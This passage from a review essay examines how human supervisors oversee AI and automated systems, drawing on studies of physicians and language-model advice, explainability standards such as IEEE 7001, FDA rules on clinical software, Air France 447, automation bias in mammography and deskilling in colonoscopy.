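| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

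Physicians often gave up a correct answer because they took a passage as proof when it was merely on topic. Such a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without settling the question, so links to sources may not be enough to solve the problem. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that such a passage doesn't verify anything, but a busy doctor can't easily tell it from one that does.

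The counts also show how the physicians did against the override condition. They held out against CORA rightly in 31 cases and wrongly in 61. CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of them. They were still far from deferring blindly. Multiple-choice questions also give the model an advantage it would not have in a clinic.

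The evidence on citations is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have read the cited passage more generously.

Less experienced doctors may gain most from a language model's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions for rare blood diseases improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it, much as heatmaps had not protected clinicians from biased suggestions in Jabbour's study.

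#### Whether the newer results agree

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI across 420 papers, with AI agents doing the searching and reading. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison.

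The result for explanations did change, and they were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones, because people can also make larger gains by more often following a system that outperforms them. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that their agents may have misread some papers and that their own checks were small.

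The newer trials confirm most of the older findings. Language models help many professionals, and the reasons the models give seem more useful than heatmaps were, but there is still little evidence that explanations make professionals better at catching a system's errors. Most of the models in these trials were well behind the best available in 2026. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so the supervisor would need to be more selective about overriding it, and the remaining errors could be harder to notice.

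### Recording a judgment first

Seeing an output early can anchor a supervisor by pulling her own judgment towards it. The obvious remedy is to make her record an answer before the system shows its own. Because her answer is then independent, agreement is some evidence that the output is correct, and disagreement is easier to notice. Experience alone doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even very experienced readers of mammograms often follow wrong suggestions.

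The physicians in Chanda's study all answered before seeing CORA's answer, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Recording an answer first evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will stick to it. The study didn't test whether more physicians would have given up correct answers if they had seen CORA's answer first.

There is also some evidence against forming an independent view before seeing the system's output. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. Doctors who have already formed a hypothesis may dismiss good advice along with bad. An independent view is also a weak basis for overriding the system if the person's own judgment is poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence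 Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians facing deliberately difficult cases chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of the decisions they made without AI advice.

How much time answering first adds depends on what the supervisor would otherwise have done. A radiologist who reads every scan in full anyway loses little more than the few seconds it takes to type "no bleed". But suppose that reading a scan from scratch takes four minutes and checking the tool's reading takes two. Answering first on 50 scans would then add 100 minutes to a shift, and the hospital would lose the time it probably bought the tool to save. Fok and Weld note that methods that force people to think harder about a system's advice generally slow them down, require more effort and leave them less satisfied.

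A hospital could reasonably ask the radiologist for a first answer, before she sees the tool's, in cases where a wrong output would do serious harm and she has time to respond, and in a random sample of the rest. For the sample, it could later compare her first answer, the tool's answer and her final decision with the confirmed diagnosis. It could then count how many errors were corrected and how many right answers were changed to wrong ones, and tell her whether her overrides were helping.

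## How experts' needs differ from those of lay people

The patient also receives the result of her head scan, but while the radiologist decides whether to overrule the tool, she decides whether to accept the diagnosis, ask for a second opinion or go to another hospital next time. More generally, a supervisor decides whether to intervene, while a lay person decides whether to use, accept, avoid or contest a system. Most of the differences in what they need to know come from these decisions.

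### What each decision requires

Zednik's example of a bank loan shows how experts and lay people need different information. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan because the applicant has too much debt. The employee who makes the decision needs to know which debts the system counted, because she can override the recommendation if the applicant has already repaid one of them. The applicant needs to know which debt to repay before he applies again, or how to correct the bank's record.

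*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) lists the kinds of question an explanation might answer. A refused applicant's question is "how to be?", meaning what would have to change to produce a different outcome. The employee supervising the system may learn more from "how to still be?", meaning what could change without affecting the outcome. If an extra €50 of monthly income would turn the refusal into an approval, the case is close and deserves her attention.

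Winikoff and colleagues also want an explanation to indicate how far it generalises. In their example, a loan decision depends mainly on the applicant's salary, but only while certain other factors stay within a range. An employee who has handled hundreds of applications might guess this, but an applicant who hears only that his salary was too low might find a better-paid job, apply again and not understand the second refusal.

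Some lay people first need to know that they are dealing with an autonomous system. In the draft of the IEEE standard, as Winfield and colleagues describe it, the first requirements for the general public are that the system should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. A visitor to a care home could use this information to decide whether to stay out of a robot's view, but the robot's operator would learn nothing new from it.

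The right vocabulary depends on the reader's training. A scan tool might show a radiologist "hyperdense focus, left frontal lobe, 62%". Changing "hyperdense focus" to "bright spot" would not help the patient much, because she doesn't know whether a bright spot is dangerous or what doctors usually do about one. A good explanation for her leaves out the technical terms and adds the consequences that a radiologist would infer, so it may well be longer than the radiologist's version. Experts need more information than lay people about the evidence for an output and less about what it means, rather than simply more detail.

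Experts and lay people also need information at different times. An expert supervising a system needs it before the output takes effect, and she may have only seconds. A lay person usually decides before agreeing to use a system or after hearing its decision, so she often has time to read an explanation or ask someone about it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes a similar division. It identifies the risk for users and affected people as poorly explained decisions and effects, and the risk for experts as being unable to understand the system's behaviour. But the catalogue groups all users with the people affected, so it is unclear whether a radiologist who uses an AI application belongs in that group or with the experts.

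The division between experts and lay people is also less clear in practice. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people take on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. Winikoff and colleagues therefore do not sort the requirements in their scoresheet by type of person. A radiologist, for example, may need the patient's version of an explanation as well as her own, because she might have to tell the patient why she disagreed with the tool.

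### Two people and one insulin system

Automated insulin delivery departs from the usual division of decisions, because a lay person intervenes while the system runs and a professional reviews the results later. Gaube and colleagues analyze this case in an appendix to their framework. The algorithm adjusts the background supply of insulin automatically, often while the patient sleeps. The patient or a parent enters meals, starts the mealtime doses, and watches for problems. The clinician prescribes the system, adjusts its settings, and usually reviews the records every three months.

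Gaube and colleagues describe these roles and the tools available to each person. The table sets out what information each would need.

| Stage | What the clinician needs | What the patient or parent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Which patients the system suits, how well it worked in tests on them, and how each setting changes the dose | What the system does alone and what she must still do; what each alarm means; how to switch to manual control |
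| During use | At each review, the time the patient spent within, above and below the target range, and any repeated pauses in insulin | Current glucose and its direction, insulin still active from earlier doses, and whether the sensor and pump are working |
| At a doubtful dose | If the family calls, the readings, settings and safety limits that produced the dose | The reading and meal entry behind the dose, a way to check the reading, and a safe choice if she remains unsure |
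| After an error | A full record of readings, doses, alarms and overrides, with any illness or exercise that the system didn't record | What to do now, whom to call, and whether it is safe to turn the automation back on |

Lay people and experts can need different information about the same fault. When a child lies on the glucose sensor, the pressure can make it report a falsely low level, and the system then cuts the insulin. The parent, woken by an alarm, needs to know that this can happen and that a finger-prick test can check the reading. The clinician, who sees the record weeks later, needs to notice that the readings fell and recovered abruptly, or she might reduce the child's night-time insulin to prevent low levels that never occurred.

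If a blocked pump tube keeps some insulin from reaching the child, the display will overestimate how much is still active, because it bases its estimate on the doses the pump has recorded. Similarly, the light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. A parent needs a plain warning that glucose is still rising despite the recorded doses, and instructions for checking the pump. An engineer investigating the fault would want to see the algorithm's prediction error, but it would help the parent very little.

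Gaube and colleagues list five options for a patient or parent faced with a doubtful dose: accept it, override it with a manual dose, adjust the temporary target, do a finger-prick test, or turn the automation off. A professional supervisor would have similar options. The parent therefore needs information as quickly as a professional would, but in words that assume no medical education. If a designer classified her as a lay person and gave her only a leaflet, she would understand the information but not have it when she needed to decide.

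A parent lives with the system all day. A clinician can set aside 20 minutes to study a chart, but a parent might have to interpret the display while driving home from school. Gaube and colleagues count a manageable mental workload among the aims of the treatment and list alarm fatigue as a risk.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE published its transparency standard in March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). The standard sets levels from 0 to 5 for each group of people who deal with a system. The table gives the levels for users, based on the wording that Schor and colleagues reproduce, and illustrates them with an insulin system.

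| Level | What the user gets | Example for an insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A pump with no instructions |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works, with scenarios | A manual that describes what happens after a large meal |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator for practising the response to falling glucose |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | An answer to "why did you stop the insulin?" |
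| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | An answer to "what would you do if she skipped lunch?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running account that gives a nurse and a parent different details |

The draft let a designer skip lower levels for end users, for example by supplying the interactive material of level 2 without the manual of level 1. But for accident investigators, each level included the ones below it. A system complied with the draft if it reached level 1 for just one group of people, so a hospital that knew only that a system was compliant would know almost nothing about what its radiologists would receive. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels through an assessment of the ethical risks.

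Schor et al. and Winikoff et al. both describe a single scale for users, and in their accounts the difference between expert and lay users appears in the standard's worked examples. Winikoff et al. report that clinicians using a medical diagnosis system should get levels 1 to 4. According to Schor et al., video creators facing automated moderation and people applying for loans should get levels 1 to 3. Of these users, only the clinicians would therefore be able to ask "what if?"

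This is reasonable for the clinicians. A doctor who asks whether the diagnosis would change if the patient had no fever can find out how much it depends on one uncertain measurement. But loan applicants need to know what would happen if they repaid a debt, so it seems wrong to deny them the same function. A "what if?" answer may be the most useful kind for them. If the lender worries that applicants would exploit the function by misreporting their circumstances, that is a reason to check what they report.

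#### Why "explainability" meant something for non-experts

The draft treated explainability as a subset of transparency and defined it as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A detailed log could make a system transparent to an engineer without making it explainable, because a non-expert such as a care-home resident couldn't understand the log.

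Winfield and colleagues present this as a workable definition for the standard, not one that everyone should adopt. They wanted it to stay close to existing research and to cover people with very different knowledge. An untrained user may need an explanation of behaviour that is obvious to the engineer who repairs the machine, so the drafters reserved a term for information that untrained users can understand.

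The definition suits domain expert users poorly. A radiologist is an expert on scans but often not on neural networks. If "accessible to non-experts" means that her patient could follow the explanation, the explanation will probably leave out anatomical detail she needs. If it means only that she needs no training in machine learning, the explanation could include medical language. A designer would have to specify which kind of expertise the reader lacks.

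The drafters also discussed whether a log was enough or whether people needed an explanation in context. An explanation is easier to use, but the system producing it has to interpret events and may misinterpret them. It makes sense to give a supervisor both. A clinician can compare the stated reason for an insulin dose with the logged readings, while a parent at 3 a.m. depends much more on the stated reason being right.

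#### What the levels leave out

The test for each level is whether the required feature is present, which is easy to check but doesn't measure how good the feature is. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the medical diagnosis example doesn't require establishing whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons. It also leaves out the system's confidence, the range of cases in which the explanation holds, and contrastive questions such as "why a bleed rather than a calcification?".

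These omissions have become more important since the standard appeared. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot can now answer "why?" and "what if?" questions in seconds. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities in a city, it provided many of the types of explanation on their scoresheet, but they found no information about steps taken to make its answers reflect its real reasons. The standard's definition of transparency requires honesty, so an invented reason shouldn't count. But a purchaser who checks only that the chatbot answers could fail to notice that a reason is invented.

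#### The designers who doubted the levels

Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers and showed each of them either the video or the credit scenario, with one level from 1 to 3. The standard recommended each of these levels for the scenario. Only four designers found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

Their reasons often concerned what a lay person could do with the information. One said that a loan applicant needs to know the next steps and how to improve his score, since otherwise the explanation merely justifies the lender's decision. Another thought that a creator who had spent hours on a video would be frustrated to learn why the platform had rejected it. Had the creator known the rules in advance, he could have made a different video. A third saw no point in explaining how a lender uses personal data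 after the applicant has handed it over. These objections support matching information to the decisions a person still has time to make.

Schor and colleagues also surveyed 40 designers, including the 22, and found that higher levels did not always seem harder to provide, although the standard generally treats them as more challenging. Half of the 32 who rated interactive training material (level 2) found it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of the 31 who rated explanations of the latest activity (level 3). Continuous explanation (level 5) seemed difficult to 26 of 32. The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 24 of the 40 named.

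The study was about non-expert users, so it does not show that the levels are wrong for clinicians or pilots. It also measured only designers' opinions, and none of the applicants or creators tried an explanation. The interviews took place in late 2021, before the standard was published, and designers who later had examples might have been less doubtful. Even so, a standard that designers find too vague will do little to help any group of users.

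### The US exemption for clinical software

US law on medical software distinguishes between professionals and lay people. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear it. One condition is that the recommendations go to a health care professional. Another is that she can independently review the basis for them, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on the software.

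In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The new version recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and, in plain language, how it developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and any important data that are missing. Software for urgent decisions generally falls outside the exemption, since the professional may not have time to review this information. The 2026 version is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

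A program that reads a patient's record, recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind its choice could qualify for the exemption if it were offered to doctors, but not if it were offered to parents, however clear the explanation was. The FDA leaves some low-risk software for patients alone under other policies, but the Act treats a professional's review as a safeguard that a lay person can't provide.

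The exemption does not cover everything that a professional can check. It excludes software that analyses medical images, so the head-scan tool remains a device even if the radiologist can examine every highlighted spot. It also excludes software that analyses the pattern of readings from a glucose sensor.

This is a sensible use of the difference between experts and lay people, but it assumes that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will review it well, and they may not. The physicians in Chanda's dermatology experiment could read every passage that the system cited, yet many gave up a correct answer because a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Legally requiring makers to provide the evidence doesn't ensure that a tired doctor will read it carefully.

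### Experiments with experts and novices

If the argument so far is right, knowledge of a field changes how people use the same information. Several experiments support this, although few of them compare working professionals with the lay people they serve.

In 2020, Nourani, King and Ragan showed experts and novices in a subject an image classifier that explained its outputs. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw its errors early and others saw them late. Experts who saw errors early formed a poor impression that continued to lower their trust. Experts who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust as they observed the system's performance. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they didn't know enough to recognise its errors.

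This suggests that the two groups need different introductions. A novice needs someone to tell her where the system fails, since she may not discover it herself. An expert will notice many failures, but she needs to know how common they are, so that two errors on her first morning don't persuade her to ignore the system for a year. A figure for overall accuracy may therefore help the expert most when she starts using the system.

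Users' preferences can mislead designers, especially when the users are lay people. In 2021, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert compared visual and written explanations of a model's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual ones but understood them significantly less well. Combining pictures and text improved understanding, especially among lay users, and the explanations remained easy to use.

Wang and Yin (2021) tested explanations of a model's predictions on two tasks. Most people have some intuitions about the first, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but few about the second, predicting the type of trees covering a patch of land. For the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations did not improve people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty or the accuracy of their trust. For the more familiar task, an explanation showing how much each factor contributed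 to the prediction helped in more of these ways. Knowing something about a subject seems to give people a standard for judging the stated reasons. However, the participants were lay people, whose intuitions about crime are very different from a judge's expertise.

Members of the same profession also differ. In a 2021 experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Yet wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI system or a person, so the radiologists' scepticism did little to protect them. In 2023, much the same team tested correct advice with and without marks on the image. The non-radiologists benefited considerably from marked advice attributed to an AI system, probably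 because the marks showed them where to look, which a radiologist would more often know already. The experiment did not test whether marks would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

A more recent trial suggests that lay people can struggle even when a system is good at the task. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked members of the public to decide what was wrong in written medical scenarios and how urgently to seek care. Language models working alone usually identified a relevant condition, but people using the same models did no better than a control group using their usual sources at home. Some of the people using the models left out important details when describing symptoms, and the models' replies often mixed good and bad suggestions. A doctor knows which symptoms to mention and can rule out an implausible suggestion, but a lay person may need the system to ask for missing information,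 which matters more to her than a detailed justification of the answer.

Together, these experiments favour giving experts evidence they can test and giving lay people more help in using the answer. They don't establish a single best format for either group. "Expert" meant a specialist in one experiment and a person with some relevant knowledge in another, and the tasks ranged from classifying pictures to diagnosing patients.

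### When different groups want the same things

A recent survey seems to challenge the idea that different groups of people need different information. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) questioned 400 people about generative AI: 250 end users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers or policy experts. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency means and what it should achieve, centred on accuracy and privacy.

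The groups differed much more in how well current practice served them. Only 28% of end users said that it reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues attribute this partly to builders' greater influence over which transparency features exist. On this view, providing the features that everyone already wants is more urgent than designing separate ones for each group.

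The survey asked about 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, independent audits and ways to seek redress. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If a feature scored 85 for importance and 50% of people said it was available, the gap would be 35. The gaps were substantially larger for end users than for builders.

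The gap is a rough measure, because a rating of 85 and an availability of 85% measure different things. The percentage also excludes people who were unsure whether they had the feature. Builders may know where to find documents that end users never see, so part of the gap could come from poor presentation rather than missing features, though for end users that is almost as bad.

Experts and lay people can agree on broad aims and still have different needs in a particular decision. A radiologist and her patient both want an accurate result, but they need different information to decide what to do about it. Smith and colleagues similarly found that people's priorities shifted with the scenario they were given, and that people took a more professional view when the task called for one.

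The survey's three groups, end users, builders and policymakers, don't separate supervisors from other people. End users could include both a nurse who checks AI-written notes at work and a student who plans holidays with a chatbot. Builders are closer to superusers, and policymakers usually write or advise on rules without operating a system. Smith and colleagues also compared people by technical skill, but they measured coding and AI expertise, which would put many experienced surgeons in the low group. *LLM-FACETS* has a separate profile for domain experts.

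To test the difference properly, researchers would need to give professionals and lay people the same output and ask each group to make the decision it faces in practice. For an insulin system, they could show clinicians and parents the same faulty dose, vary the explanation, and measure whether parents kept the child safe that night and whether clinicians corrected the right setting at the next review.

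## Why informed supervisors still miss failures

A supervisor can know a system well, have a clear display and still miss a failure or respond badly to it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, written mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave people the rest, which is mostly handling abnormal situations. But automating the routine work removes the practice that kept people good at handling those situations.

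Bainbridge described this loss in operators' manual skill, their memory and their knowledge of the plant's current state. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person overshoots, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. And someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

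A person usually takes over after something has gone wrong, so the job then needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected. The final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, gives the following sequence.

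| Time since the autopilot disconnected (min:s) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot on the right takes the controls and makes a nose-up input. The automatic thrust control also disconnects. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot calls out that they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
| 0:31 | The left speed display becomes correct again. The aircraft has climbed by about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
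| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying copilot selects full thrust and keeps making nose-up inputs. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:10 | The flying copilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 4:23 | The recordings end. |

The original failure was small, and the left display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. Setting the pitch and thrust values in the written procedure for unreliable airspeed would have kept the aircraft safe. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

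The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The BEA found that neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. This differs slightly from Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, because the copilots had never had much chance to acquire these skills. They also lacked a clear message that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. Poor coordination and surprise made matters worse. Still, the BEA's criticism of the safety model is very close to Bainbridge's. Designers had assumed that a crew could steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure, all of which required the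 crew to understand the situation within seconds of taking over.

### Failing attention

Flight 447's autopilot alerted the pilots when it disconnected, but a supervisor may have to notice a failure without any alert. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people stop watching a display effectively after about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. In those experiments, servicemen who watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a similarly uneventful job, and she was looking away from the road.

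An alarm can monitor the system, but most of its warnings may be false, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the supervisor keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit applies less clearly to people who are actively working. In English breast screening, two readers usually examine each mammogram, and both may tire towards the end of the same batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial, covering about 1.2 million women, that tested whether reversing the order for the second reader would help. It did not improve detection, and the readers did not find fewer cancers as they worked through a batch. Having to make a decision about every image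 may have kept them attentive. A hospital that changes the radiologist's job from reading scans to waiting for a tool to make a mistake could therefore create an attention problem it didn't have before.

#### Rotation

The usual remedy is to rotate supervisors before their attention fades. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. His subjects were servicemen doing an artificial task, so the result supports rotation in principle but doesn't show how often a control room should rotate its staff. The mammography trial was very large and involved professionals, but it varied the order of their work and didn't test breaks.

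Rotation also has a drawback that follows from Bainbridge's own argument. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes beside her predecessor to build a picture of the situation, the staff time for each half-hour watch rises by 50%, to 45 minutes. Without the overlap, she may be rested but not know what has been happening. On flight 447, the captain stayed for his relief's briefing but left no specific instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. Rotation therefore suits work with independent cases, such as checking scans, better than work that requires following a developing situation.

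Giving supervisors part of the task may work better than having them take turns only monitoring it. A navigator who plots the next course change has a reason to look at the traffic, so she will probably notice a missing vessel sooner than one who only watches a screen.

### Automation bias

A supervisor may be fully attentive and still accept a wrong output. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

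| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed towards ratings that were too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary follow-up.

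The experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of how much harm it does. A tool that gave wrong ratings for 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to stay in use. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that could also explain part of the gap. Other laboratory studies have the same weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with six readers and a 30% error rate that was presented as showing the direction of the effect, not its frequency.

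In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience protected readers better than it did in Dratsch's study. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, but the contrast suggests that experts resist some kinds of wrong output more easily than others. A reader can examine a marked vessel and recognise a harmless variation, but has nothing specific to check when the AI gives a rating on a scale.

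Good tools can still bring a large net benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Automation bias affects overall results less when the tool is rarely wrong. But good overall results can hide the bias, because the supervisor may still be accepting most of the few errors she is there to catch.

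#### Discrimination that no single case reveals

Some errors are hard to see however carefully the supervisor looks at each output. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

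The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less gender-biased with the fair system, although their own preferences still influenced what they decided. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

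No real applicant gained or lost a job or loan in the experiment, so people might take more care at work, or less when they are short of time. Still, most experiments on oversight lack such a large sample of professionals. The result is also easy to understand, because a recommendation to reject one woman with a slightly weak application looks reasonable to a recruiter, who would need to compare many similar men and women to see the pattern. The best remedy here is for someone to monitor the totals and correct the system, because recruiters told to be more suspicious of each recommendation would still have no grounds for suspicion.

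#### Planted test failures

Warning supervisors about bias does little to stop them from missing errors they could detect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These measures are sensible, but confidence figures and explanations have often failed to help people reject wrong outputs.

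A more direct approach is to plant failures and see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. This makes threats appear more often, and *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe et al., 2013) found that trained screeners missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. Planted failures may not improve a radiologist's overrides, though, because a screener searches for objects, while a radiologist also has to decide whether to disagree with a tool.

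Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator will stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Planted errors could also make radiologists do worse if they led them to override more right answers than wrong ones. Without feedback, people may not even become suspicious. In Dratsch's experiment, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ones.

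A hospital could reduce these risks by planting old scans with confirmed diagnoses, telling the radiologist the answer immediately, and including cases where the tool was right. The software would also have to keep the test cases out of real patients' records. The hospital could then at least measure how often each radiologist catches an error.

### Loss of skill

Loss of skill is harder to detect, because with a good system it doesn't show until someone has to work without the system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the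 examination determined whether the tool was on.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained statistically significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

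This was an observational study, so it cannot show that the tool caused the decline. No comparable group of doctors worked without AI over the same winter, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. For example, the patients were slightly younger in the second period, and the adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

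The doctors' workload is one such factor. The second period also included 734 examinations with AI, for a total of at least 1,382, compared with 795 in the first period. Doctors who perform 74% more examinations in roughly the same time may be more hurried or tired. The evidence of harm to patients is also limited, since the average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

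| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, which weakens the trial's evidence. That phase also came, on average, well over a year after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

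Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish result reflects habit more than forgotten skill. For example, a doctor might search the screen less actively because she is used to a tool that marks things for her. Even a temporary decline would be a problem for a hospital on the day the tool broke down.

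#### Practice without the system

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Some operators seem to have wanted this practice. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

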